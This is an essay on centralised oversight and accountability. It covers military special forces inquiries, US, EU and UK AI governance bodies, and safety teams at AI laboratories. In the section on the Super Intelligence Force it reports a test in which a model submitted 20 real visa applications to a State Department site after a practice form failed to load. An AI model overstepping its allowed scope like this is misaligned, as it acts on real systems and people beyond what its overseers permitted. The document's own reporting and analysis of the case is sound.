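SOCOM's headquarters has also had gaps in its knowledge. GAO's *Special Operations Forces* (2022) counted 28 active structures for commanding special forces, mainly in the Middle East and Africa. Defense One (2022) reports that SOCOM had no central way to collect data on them and relied on occasional requests to other commands. SOCOM's staffing figures for 2018 to 2021 were incomplete.

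Thirteen people have held the assistant secretary's post since 2017, for an average of less than nine months each. One of SOCOM's small submarines for Navy SEALs was running four years and nine months late. At that average, about six assistant secretaries would serve during the delay. Each could truthfully say that others were responsible for most of it, so the problem of many hands returns even with only one person in the post at a time.

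Even so, eight of the nine programmes GAO reviewed met their cost goals. Four were early and five were late. GAO had picked the most expensive programmes and those already marked for special attention, so they may not represent the other 70 or more. The office reorganised in February 2026 and gained a second deputy responsible for overseeing SOCOM. The department also accepted GAO's advice to write down clear rules on access. But an official said in January that the office did not intend to add posts for monitoring purchases.

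Congress learned most of this from its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The Senate Armed Services Committee was worried about the office, and GAO interviewed both sides and collected documents from the programmes. The assistant secretary also lacked some information about SOCOM, so the committee would have received an incomplete account if it had relied on that official.

### The inquiry into UK Special Forces

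British special forces already had a single commander, the Director Special Forces, throughout the period that a public inquiry is now examining. The inquiry is investigating allegations that Special Air Service (SAS) soldiers executed Afghan men and children during night raids between mid-2010 and mid-2013. It is also examining whether people concealed the killings and whether the military police investigated them properly. The government set it up in December 2022 under Charles Haddon-Cave, who had led the Nimrod review. JURIST's *UK Ministry of Defense confirms UK Special Forces at center of Afghanistan* (2023) reports that the defence secretary publicly confirmed in July 2023 that the inquiry focuses on special forces. The inquiry has not yet published findings, so the accounts below are allegations.

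The most senior former special forces officer to accuse the leadership of suppressing evidence, known as N1466, oversaw operations at the director's headquarters in 2010 and 2011. The Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan's *Summary of N1466's Evidence Heard During Concerns and Complaints Part 2* covers the evidence he gave at a closed hearing in 2024. In February 2011 he noticed reports of raids that listed far more dead Afghans than captured weapons. After one raid, soldiers reported nine dead men and three weapons, according to the BBC's *SAS war crime evidence suppressed, inquiry hears*. Soldiers also took detainees back into buildings to help with searches, then reported shooting them for reaching for a weapon. N1466 accepted that a single high count could have an innocent explanation, but he kept seeing high counts.

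N1466 alleges that in 2011 he gave the director evidence of possible crimes. British law required commanders to tell the Royal Military Police if someone under their command might have committed a serious crime. N1466 says the director instead ordered a review of the squadron's tactics. An SAS officer carried it out, spoke only to members of the regiment and accepted the accounts of the men under suspicion. N1466 also alleges that the next director, who took over in 2012, knew there was a problem and failed to act. The inquiry's rules prevent the press from naming the directors he accuses.

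If N1466's account is right, the director was a gatekeeper between the units and the police. N1466 described a "funnel" that carried a vast amount of information up to the director. N1466 could have gone to the police himself, and says he deeply regrets that he didn't do so sooner. He feared that colleagues would shun him and that senior officers would treat him differently. Changing a few words in an annual appraisal could prevent a promotion. He went to the police in January 2015, after returning to headquarters and concluding that the killings had continued at least into 2013. By then the military police had opened their own investigation.

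Having a single commander did not stop responsibility from being spread across many people either. The reports went through three levels before reaching headquarters, and N1466 agreed there had been a "failure of leadership at every step of that ladder". Afghanistan took up less than a quarter of his time. The campaign was well established and seemed to need less attention than newer ones elsewhere. Leaders at Strategic Command had made a similar assumption about nuclear weapons before the flight from Minot.

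Another officer, then the second most senior in special forces, says in the BBC's *SAS troops accused of war crimes not referred to police* that the director did not go to the police partly because some of the evidence had come through a rival special forces regiment. If so, a sibling unit had provided the kind of second check that a single command can lose, and headquarters gave it less weight because of who had sent it. Suspecting a rival of exaggerating may have been reasonable, but the police were better placed to find out whether it had.

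The director who took over in 2012 rejects the allegations. He told the BBC that none of his senior commanders had raised concerns or produced evidence of unlawful killings in his three years in charge, so he had nothing to refer to the police. The 2011 director did not reply to the BBC. In the *N1788 Evidence Summary* from the Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan, a staff officer who worked for N1466 described that director as a man with very high standards who was as hard on himself as on others.

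The military police investigation, Operation Northmoor, began in 2014, examined 675 allegations and closed in 2019 without referring anyone for prosecution. Forces News' *Alleged SAS executions and claims of a cover-up* reports that the Ministry of Defence accepted that the investigation should have started earlier, but maintained that there was too little evidence to prosecute. Alan Pughsley, a former chief constable who reviewed Northmoor for the inquiry, called its closure "inappropriate and premature" in a preliminary report. Investigators were still interviewing Afghan witnesses when it closed. He had a higher opinion of a separate military police investigation into the killing of a boy and three teenagers in 2012, after which prosecutors had decided that the evidence was too weak to charge anyone.

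An investigator from outside the command still needs its records. *Probing UK Special Forces War Crimes in Afghanistan* (Norton-Taylor, 2025) reports Haddon-Cave's statement that someone had wiped data from a special forces headquarters computer system before the military police could seize it. The inquiry later obtained a back-up. *Military police investigator accuses senior officers of obstructing SAS murder inquiry* (Overton, 2026) reports one investigator's allegation that senior officers kept important evidence from being examined. Overton writes for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence.

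The Week's *SAS war crimes inquiry faces another setback* reports that the ministry unexpectedly disclosed a further 97 million files, which it had previously treated as outside the inquiry's scope. The ministry apologised for the delay in explaining this and later said that only about 1,200 of the files might be relevant. Haddon-Cave complained about the "somewhat casual way" the inquiry had learned of the files. The ministry says it is fully committed to the inquiry.

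Photographs may be more useful than another round of interviews. The inquiry has about 10,000 photographs taken during the raids, which do not appear to have been part of the military police investigations. The Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan's *Inquiry update newsletter March 2026* (2026) says experts in ballistics, pathology and other fields will use photographs to test the units' written accounts. Testing those accounts is particularly valuable because most of the SAS personnel the inquiry approached have refused to answer questions (Overton, *Most SAS soldiers refused to answer questions over alleged unlawful killings*, 2026).

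By September 2026 the inquiry had cost £58 million (Overton, 2026, *£58m and counting*). It has set 30 April 2027 as the deadline for evidence on the alleged killings, and lawyers think its report is more likely to come in 2028 than earlier. Many of the hearings are closed for national security reasons, so the public can't easily judge how well the inquiry is doing.

The delay also affects soldiers who did nothing wrong. Freedom Bunker's *Britain’s SAS Warns Troops Are Scared To Pull Trigger Over ‘Witch Hunts’* (2026) relays a Telegraph report in which serving officers say some soldiers are less willing to volunteer for missions where they may have to shoot. These officers have an interest in ending the inquiry, and they said nobody had refused to deploy. Still, living under suspicion for years is a burden. If the director had referred the evidence in 2011, the police might have cleared innocent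 soldiers much sooner. The defence secretary, Wes Streeting, said in November 2026 that special forces members "live under a cloud". People close to him denied that he planned to scrap the inquiry.

### Australia's inspector-general

In 2016 the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force (IGADF) began examining rumours of similar conduct by Australian special forces in Afghanistan, independently of both the military chain of command and the government. Major General Paul Brereton led the inquiry. He could compel witnesses much as a royal commission can, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Brereton IGADF redacted report released*.

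In November 2020 Brereton reported credible information about 23 incidents in which special forces allegedly killed 39 people unlawfully. Most of the alleged killings took place in 2012 and 2013, according to Australia's Department of Defence. The Afghanistan Inquiry Implementation Oversight Panel (2024) records two further incidents of cruel treatment. Brereton recommended referring 36 matters to the federal police.

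Being outside the command was probably only part of the reason he got further, since the British military police were outside the SAS too. The Department of Defence's *Afghanistan Inquiry Reform Program* (2024) explains that his inquiry was also administrative, not criminal. He could therefore publish what he considered credible without enough evidence to convict a particular soldier. Northmoor could close without a prosecution and leave the public knowing little about what had happened. The Australian public at least had an official account, although the people accused in it had not had a criminal trial.

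Some people complained that Brereton's inquiry had bullied witnesses or treated them unfairly. Two outside reviewers, one of them a former chief justice of Tasmania, listened to interview recordings and rejected the substance of all the allegations.

Senior commanders were a harder problem. After Brereton's report, the defence chief asked for a second inquiry into whether commanders could have noticed the alleged crimes. IGADF's *Inquiry into the Cultural Context* (2026) found that the systems for checking conduct in the special forces had become "depleted and largely unreliable". Higher commanders did not learn about serious problems early, and misleading reports falsely reassured them for a long time. The inquiry did not find that commanders at any level knew of the alleged war crimes or reasonably suspected them.

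This finding is limited by the evidence behind it. The inspector-general dropped the requirement to interview witnesses whom criminal investigators might need. The second inquiry could read Brereton's evidence but did not interview his witnesses, so it may have missed things that some people knew. Afghan Paper's *توجیه استرالیایی ها برای قتل افغان‌ها* (2026) also says that, according to the report, some commanders knew soldiers were placing weapons beside dead civilians and did nothing. That fits the finding only if those commanders believed the weapons were placed to cover up something less serious than murder, and even then they should have asked questions.

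In 2024 Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, nevertheless stripped several commanders of medals they had received for their service in Afghanistan. TRT World's *Australia strips commanders' medals over Afghanistan war crime allegations* reports him saying that nobody was suggesting they had known about the alleged crimes. He argued that commanders often receive credit for what their units do, so they must also accept responsibility for the failings. This resembles the hierarchical responsibility that Thompson rejected, but it is milder because Marles took back an honour without declaring anyone guilty of a crime.

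The head of the Australian SAS Association called the decision a betrayal of officers who could not have seen what happened in a remote village. Andrew Hastie, an opposition politician who had commanded SAS troops in Afghanistan, thought responsibility should reach higher. He said people in the chain of command who saw presentations with kill counts and pictures of the dead had a duty to ask questions. His standard seems more useful than blaming everyone above a certain rank, because it depends on what each person saw.

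In October 2026, the inspector-general's office released a summary of the second inquiry's report, which it had prepared five years earlier. The defence chief accepted that the military had effectively lost control of its special forces, according to The Queenslander's *Consequences murky for out-of-control special forces* (2026). Asked in parliament how many commanders had been punished or dismissed, he did not give a number. The Greens senator David Shoebridge complained that junior soldiers faced prosecution while senior officers had kept their pensions and promotions. Prosecutors have charged two former special forces soldiers with murder as a war crime, and both deny it.

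An outside inspector also depends on people who are willing to talk. In 2024 a court sentenced David McBride, a former army lawyer, to almost six years in prison for leaking classified documents that exposed allegations of war crimes. A government may have good reasons to punish leaks of military secrets. But if the only people who can bypass a gatekeeper risk prison by doing so, the government needs to give them a legal channel they trust before the next scandal.

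### One department and many committees

When Congress merged agencies into the Department of Homeland Security, it put them under one secretary but largely kept the committees that had overseen them separately. In 2004 the commission on the September 2001 attacks complained that the department's leaders had to appear before 88 committees and subcommittees. Spending one working day a year on each, including preparation, would take up more than a third of the secretary's working year. The secretary can send deputies, but then several people are answering for the department again.

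The committees can also have a many-hands problem. Like separate inspectors, each may see only part of the trouble at Riverside. If people later fall ill, the city council's health and finance committees can each say they asked reasonable questions about their own subject. The council can blame a single director, but voters can't tell which councillors should have noticed the trouble.

Dividing the committees can help the director too. She can tell the finance committee that the health committee insisted on more tests, and tell the health committee that there was no money for them. Both claims may be true, since committees can give contradictory instructions, and it would be unfair to punish her for failing to follow all of them.

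Combining all the committees would also have drawbacks. A committee that has followed the Coast Guard for years knows about fisheries and oil spills, while one set up to oversee homeland security might ask mainly about terrorism. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee wanted to keep the Coast Guard out of the department for similar reasons, and it is still trying to make FEMA independent. A gatekeeper would also find several committees harder to manage, because an employee whom one committee ignores can try another.

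Oversight of SOCOM's purchasing shows how accountability can work when fewer committees are involved. GAO addressed its 2026 report to the leaders of two committees, the Senate and House armed services committees. In 2024, the Senate committee had asked a specific question about the assistant secretary's oversight, and it received a detailed answer two years later. Following up is easier when a committee can't assume that someone else will do it. But SOCOM is small and its work is fairly uniform, so two committees can understand it more easily than they could everything from airport security to disaster relief.

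Congress could make one lead committee in each chamber responsible for the whole department, including checking whether it has kept its promises. The specialist committees could keep the right to see documents and question agency heads directly. At the waterworks, a single committee would then decide whether to keep the director, but the health committee could still call the chemist at Riverside without asking the director first.

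## A central authority for AI in government

On 4 October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of the US government's work on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes the new task force he leads, the *Super Intelligence Force*. Three other officials help him run it: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

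"Super intelligence" here means AI. An executive order of 29 September directed agencies to use the new term, but Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* points out that the technology did not change.

Trump had said he would model the group on the Space Force, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The resemblance is limited, because Congress created the Space Force as a military service with its own people and budget, while the leaders of the new group all keep their other jobs. Clayton also has to rebuild a depleted intelligence office. He has no background in technology, but he once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets.

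### Coordinator or policeman

Trump gave the Force the task of "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government". His announcement, which Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) quotes at length, did not say that the Force could give agencies orders, spend money, demand documents from a company or stop anyone from using a model. Within 120 days, the Force has to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the government should do.

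The White House at first released few details, so most of what outsiders know about the charter comes from press reports. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the charter requires the group to address threats from AI while preventing overregulation. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that the group will consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to report security breaches. The group's members include the vice president and the defence secretary.

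The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) counts the 120 days from that date, which would make the report due around 12 February 2027. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that the White House established the group for 120 days, so the group may end when its report is due.

The members divided the work among three committees. Michael took incident reporting, Kupor took critical infrastructure such as power and water, and Ferguson took law enforcement. They also asked the president's science advisers to report on the risks in a study led by David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's previous AI "czar". They did not discuss new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

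The table sets out the six powers a central office usually needs.

| Power | The Super Intelligence Force | Who else holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and removing unit heads | None announced | The president |
| Money | None announced | Congress and the departments |
| Moving staff | None announced | The departments |
| Setting tasks | Divides work among its own members and makes requests of agencies | The president |
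| Demanding information | Is designing a reporting system and may recommend a legal duty to report | Some states, including California |
| Stopping work | None announced | The Commerce Department through export controls; the FTC and Justice Department through legal action |

The Force is formally a coordinator, but in October its leaders warned AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Clayton says in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) that Americans want to know that the government is policing the industry.

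The warning is more credible than the table suggests, because Ferguson, one of the people giving it, also runs the FTC. If a company annoys the Force, the FTC may examine its products. Ferguson's two posts give the group some of the influence that earlier coordinators of military space lacked. They also make it harder to tell whether an FTC investigation reflects the agency's own judgement or the White House's wishes.

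### What the companies tell the government

The Force's first case concerned Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In a test, Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

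Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and disclosed it publicly in October. The Force then told the company to help anyone affected and prevent a repeat, and Clayton cited the case as a reason to consider mandatory reporting. If Anthropic had not reported it, the State Department might have seen only some badly filled-in forms. The Force has no inspectors to find such cases, so it depends on companies to report them, as a water director depends on the managers' monthly reports.

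Michael is now designing a system for companies to warn the government about breaches and other failures. The day after the first meeting, three federal agencies published advice on preparing for incidents during training, but companies don't have to follow it.

In November the Force began to offer companies liability relief in return. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, relaying a Bloomberg report, says officials at a closed meeting on 12 November urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, so that AI companies would be more willing to report them. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes the relief as protecting companies whose defences an AI-driven attack has overwhelmed. The two accounts leave some doubt about whether the relief would also cover a laboratory whose model carried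 out an attack, which would be harder to justify than relief for the victim.

Limiting liability could work, but it has a drawback. Suppose a laboratory would face $10 million in fines and lawsuits for reporting an incident, and $30 million if it were caught hiding one. As with the water director's skipped tests, hiding the incident is cheaper on average if the chance of discovery is below one in three. Halving the cost of reporting lowers that threshold to one in six, which gives the laboratory more reason to report.

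The laboratory also has less reason to be careful after the change. Suppose a safeguard costing $400,000 a year would cut the yearly chance of an incident from 10% to 5%. For a laboratory that reports its incidents, the safeguard saves an average of $500,000 a year before the change but only $250,000 afterwards, so it no longer pays for itself. The government could get the same threshold of one in six by doubling the penalty for hiding an incident, and the safeguard would still be worth buying. But that would require a legal duty to report, which the Force has so far only considered.

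### Fewer separate checks in Washington

A small office in the U.S. Commerce Department tests new AI models. It used to be called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now has "Super Intelligence" in its name. Two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

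Some critics fear that the White House could now alter or suppress unwelcome findings. Others think the centre would gain influence and perhaps money, which it needs. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It hired and fired a director within days in April, and the next one left after a few months. The head of its parent institute now runs it as a second job. It had also stopped publishing its test results by August, before Trump announced the Force, so the Force can't have caused that.

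If the centre reported to the White House and still published its tests, Congress and outside experts could check what the White House did with them. Without publication, the White House would decide who sees the government's own evidence about the models.

The Justice Department has centralised too. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes a group that coordinates all the department's criminal and civil cases about AI and serves as its main contact with the Force. On request, prosecutors should notify the group when they want to open an AI investigation and again before they seek charges. This could stop two prosecutors from making contradictory demands of the same company. It also gives a few senior officials an early chance to discourage a case. The group's December guidance on judging companies' compliance programmes emphasises independent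 testing, continuing monitoring and limits on what AI systems may do without approval (STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026)).

These arrangements create a risk that the testers, the FTC and the prosecutors could all fail for the same reason. Their mistakes could once be independent, but all three now have a link to a White House that wants to avoid slowing the industry down. The arrangements don't prove that anyone has interfered with a test or a prosecution.

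The states are further from that influence. California already requires large developers to report critical incidents, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028 (Tam, *United States*). In November California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released proposals that would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. They would also require independent testing and let the state limit the use of AI to design its own successors (Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)). A governor has his own interests, including in the companies that pay taxes in his state, but he is unlikely to miss a danger for the same reason as the White House.

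### Who can question the Force

Congress did not create the Force, so it did not get to decide what the Force must disclose. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that it lacked a durable strategy with congressional authorisation. Committees can call the Force's leaders to testify, but different committees oversee those leaders' usual jobs. The intelligence committees oversee Clayton's, the armed services committees oversee Michael's, and others oversee the FTC and the personnel office. A question about a missed incident report could be passed from one committee to the next.

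The elections of November 2026 will probably bring tougher questions from Congress. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Those majorities can hold hearings without the president's consent, but they can't override a veto, which takes 290 and 67. Wiblin also sees signs of support in both parties for a law that would make companies report incidents to Congress. Such a law would help more than another hearing with Clayton, because Congress could compare what the Force says with what the companies reported.

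Michael warned a technology conference on 4 November that without a framework the public trusts, the "535 legislators" in Congress might write regulation that kills the industry, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. He promised that the Force would set out the existing laws for AI laboratories within a week or two. A clear list would make it easier to see where the law has gaps.

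### A regulator with powers of its own

The government has already restricted AI models without the Force. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites legal scholars who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law. But it was fast, and a regulator that had to hold a public consultation first could not have acted within days.

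Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency that would enforce safety testing and also deal with competition and personal data across the technology industry. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Zephyr Teachout objects to a narrower version, a regulator that handles only AI. She notes that AI companies have been asking for one, along with protection from state laws and from the laws against collusion. She thinks these requests would all separate AI from the law that applies to everyone else.

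Anthropic's draft bill shows what she is worried about, although it would also impose real duties. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the largest developers would have to test their models, report major incidents and accept regular outside evaluations. The government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable, imminent disaster that would cause more than $1 billion in damage or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The disaster would also have to result from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to block the model, and every other federal agency would be barred from suspending it. The bill would also override some state laws.

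A single route to a shutdown protects developers from false alarms, and the judge can stop the Commerce Department from acting hastily. But there would be no similar check if the department failed to act. In the waterworks example, only one of the checkers could close the valve, and only after a court agreed. A compromise would let several agencies ask the judge for a halt while leaving the decision to the court.

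### The Pentagon's merged AI office

The Pentagon tried a fuller merger before the White House did. In 2022 it combined several data and AI units into a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). These units included the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which had promoted AI in the military since 2018, a team of software specialists called the Defense Digital Service, and the office of the chief data officer. The head of the CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary of defence, the department's second most senior official.

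The merger gave the office its own staff, money and software, all of which the Super Intelligence Force seems to lack. The office could set common policies and build tools for everyone. But the Army, Navy and Air Force kept buying AI through their own programmes, so it could not simply tell them what to buy.

In June 2023, GAO reported that the department still had no department-wide guidance on buying AI. That December, GAO found that the department had not fully defined or identified its AI workforce, which makes it hard to say whether it has enough of these workers or where it needs them. The office was less than two years old, so this doesn't show that the merger had failed. But a single office should help most with work like writing shared guidance and agreeing on what counts as an AI job.

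In August 2025 the Pentagon made the CDAO report to Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, instead of directly to the deputy secretary. Michael runs the department's research and can connect the office with people building new weapons. But if the Army ignores a data standard, the head of the CDAO now has to persuade Michael to take up the matter before it reaches someone who can overrule both sides. An under secretary who cares about the dispute may win it faster than a neglected office that reports directly to the deputy secretary, so the effect of the move probably depends a good deal on Michael's priorities.

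The move also affects the Super Intelligence Force, which has asked Michael to design the system for reporting failures by companies whose models the military may want to use. He is also responsible for getting AI to the military quickly. He probably understands these models better than Clayton does, but if a serious incident involves a model the Pentagon depends on, the official who receives the warning will have a reason to hope it isn't serious.

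### Brussels and the national authorities

The European Union's AI Act divides supervision between the European Commission and national authorities. Through its *AI Office*, the Commission supervises general-purpose models, the large models on which many products rely. National authorities supervise most products and services that use AI, such as software for screening job applicants.

The AI Office has powers that Clayton's group does not. It can demand documents from a model's developer and test the model. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to restrict a model or take it off the market, and to fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the riskiest models must report serious incidents to the office.

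Centralising this part makes sense under Aghion and Tirole's model. A general-purpose AI model works much the same in Portugal and Finland, so an office in Brussels needs to learn about it only once, while 27 national authorities would each need their own experts. Hospitals and employers may use the same AI model in very different ways, though, and national authorities are more likely to know the local conditions.

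Supervision is harder to divide when one company makes both the model and the product, as with a chatbot. The Commission might examine the model while a national authority examines the chatbot, with each waiting for information from the other. In its November 2025 proposal, which led to the 2026 amendments, the Commission asked for sole supervision of most such systems, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. This would end the split in supervision, but it would also remove a second check on products that very many people use.

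Separate checks apply to the AI Office. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to a dangerous model, representatives of the member states advise it, and companies can challenge fines at the EU's Court of Justice. The European Parliament can question the Commission, which the office is part of. However, the Commission also wants Europe to have a successful AI industry, and the office is formally less independent of that aim than a separate agency would be. Still, more outside bodies can question the office than can easily question the Super Intelligence Force.

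### A single regulator for Britain

Britain has left AI largely to its existing regulators. Since 2023 the government has asked them to apply a few shared principles, including safety and fairness, within their own fields. The medicines regulator can judge an AI tool that reads scans, and the financial regulator can judge one that approves loans. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a single AI regulator instead.

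The case for the present system is that harm depends on how people use a model. A mistaken summary that would be a nuisance in a newsletter could kill someone in a hospital. Medical regulators already know what makes a hospital safe, while a new AI regulator would have to learn this or ask them. Several regulators may also notice different faults in the same model.

The weakness is that some problems fall between regulators. Britain has no general regulator for hiring, for example. The data-protection regulator can ask how an employer's AI tool uses personal information, and the equality regulator can ask whether it discriminates, but a rejected applicant may not know which to approach. A fault in one general-purpose model could also cause small problems in banking, hiring and medicine at once, and each regulator might think its own part too minor to pursue. Riverside had the same problem,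 because the skipped tests and the old filter looked serious only to someone who knew about both.

A single regulator could cover AI models and the gaps between existing regulators, which would still make decisions about particular uses. The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) works a little like this, since it writes the general rules while each service decides which aircraft may fly. But the MAA was never fully staffed, and AI specialists can usually earn much more in industry than in government. If Britain staffed the new regulator with the few experts the other regulators have, supervision of hospitals and banks could get worse.

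### The case for one international body

Much of this debate began with a question about international law. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp asked in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance Be Centralised?* (2020) whether the world needed one organisation for AI or could manage with many overlapping ones. They looked at the history of international bodies in other fields, such as trade and the environment.

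They found two main arguments for centralising. One organisation can have more political power than many small ones, and it saves governments the expense of sending experts to many forums. But a central body can be slow and *brittle*, meaning it adapts badly when circumstances change. It also has to choose between strict rules that few countries accept and weak rules that many accept. Two other considerations could favour either side. Countries may go *forum shopping*, choosing whichever body suits them, and separate bodies may or may not learn to coordinate without a central one.

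National bodies are imperfect evidence about this, because a president can give orders to a department but no one can give orders to a sovereign state. Still, the AI Office supports the argument about efficiency, at least for general-purpose models. The argument about power needs qualifying, because the AI Office is powerful due to its legal authority to demand evidence and impose penalties. The Super Intelligence Force includes some of the most powerful officials in Washington but has to ask agencies for help.

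The evidence on speed is mixed. The Force met 11 days after Trump announced it, so a central body can start quickly, but the Force has yet to make any rules. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before most people had heard of chatbots like ChatGPT, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. The Commission could not enforce those rules until more than five years after its proposal.

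Brittleness looks like a more serious concern than it did in 2020, though in a different form. Cihon, Maas and Kemp worried about an institution that could not change. The American testing centre, by contrast, has changed its name, leadership and relationship with the White House within months, and the Force may last only 120 days. An office that depends on one president can adapt very quickly, but companies and the public can't rely on its commitments.

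The White House accord of September 2026 illustrates the choice between strict rules and wide participation. Several leading AI companies signed it, and Clayton has said more may join. But it is voluntary, and Trump calls it only "morally binding". A stricter treaty would probably attract fewer signatures.

Forum shopping also happens inside the United States, where Anthropic's draft bill would replace some state laws with federal ones. Companies have good reason to want one set of rules, since complying with fifty is expensive. But California can now try an emergency shutdown power that the federal government has not adopted, and other governments can copy it if it works. Cihon, Maas and Kemp warned that locking in a badly designed central body could be worse than leaving governance fragmented. Their warning applies especially to a law that stops anyone else from acting, because if the chosen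 regulator fails, the states will have to persuade Congress to change the law before they can step in.

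## A safety office over a laboratory's research and product teams

A government authority usually sees an AI model only after a company has trained it and perhaps used it internally for months. People inside the company can act sooner. Large AI laboratories generally have a safety office, which tests new models, designs safeguards and advises on whether to release them. Like the water director, it is supposed to restrain several units at once, but it is also their sibling and competes with them for staff, computing power and launch dates.

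Research teams train the models, and product teams turn them into products to sell. Testing a new model uses computing power that the research teams could use to train the next one. The best person to run the test may be an engineer the research teams also want. If the safety office asks for another month of testing, the product teams have to launch a month later.

OpenAI has found it hard to protect a safety team's share of computing power. In 2023 it promised a fifth to a new Superalignment team, which was meant to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. The newsletter Obsolete cites a Fortune report that the team never received the promised computing power. The team seems to have had no means of enforcing the promise.

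Faster launches can leave a safety office less time to test each model, even if nobody cuts its budget. Suppose its testers can manage 240 days of testing a year. Each model gets 60 days if the laboratory releases four, but only 20 if it releases 12. Obsolete relays a Financial Times report from April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. A spokesperson replied that the company's safety practices were still very rigorous and that such descriptions were not very fair.

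### OpenAI's merger of safety and research

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who was already a vice-president of research and the head of alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. She became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left the company, and Saachi Jain became interim head, reporting to Glaese.

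Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the merger in a memo to staff. He wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, and so had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). He also wanted safety staff to be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models and launches.

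Chen's argument is sensible because the safety teams should now hear about plans early, as a safety chief who works for the head of production does. Glaese can also move people or computing power from research to safety without negotiating with another executive. The Next Web reports that critics reply that a safety team inside research is less independent and has less leverage to delay a product.

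The merger also affects what the chief executive and the board hear. If safety and research disagree about a model, Glaese can now settle the argument herself. She may well decide correctly, and her background in alignment makes her a less worrying choice than a head of products would be. But her superiors could easily see a unanimous recommendation and never learn that the safety team had objected.

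The merger was the latest of several changes. After dissolving the Superalignment team, OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader resigned. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most things people can.) In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded the Mission Alignment team after 16 months. Some of these teams' work continued elsewhere. A company growing this quickly will reorganise often, but doing so makes it harder for staff to know who has promised what. One former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so compartmentalised that "I could never really tell what we had promised" or who was working on it.

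### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI denied this. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story when that article appeared. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for repeating the original report and said it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team.

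The two accounts differ less than they seem to, since both describe separate senior people now handling each kind of risk. They differ on whether those people are still a team now that they have no leader of their own. In practice, Jain now has to consider the risks as a whole while also running the rest of safety systems, so she must divide her attention between catastrophic risks and other work.

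Spreading safety work across teams has some advantages. The Next Web points out that a central risk team can end up collecting warnings that nobody acts on, and that specialists who sit near the engineers may understand the models better. OpenAI had already distributed much of its preparedness work across several teams by April 2025.

The disadvantage is that some dangers don't belong to any one specialist. The three subjects the spokesperson listed match the three main risks in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It also lists dangers that OpenAI was still learning to measure, such as models that undermine safeguards or act on their own for long periods. The spokesperson did not name a leader for those. Somebody at OpenAI probably works on them, but three specialists could each leave such problems to the others.

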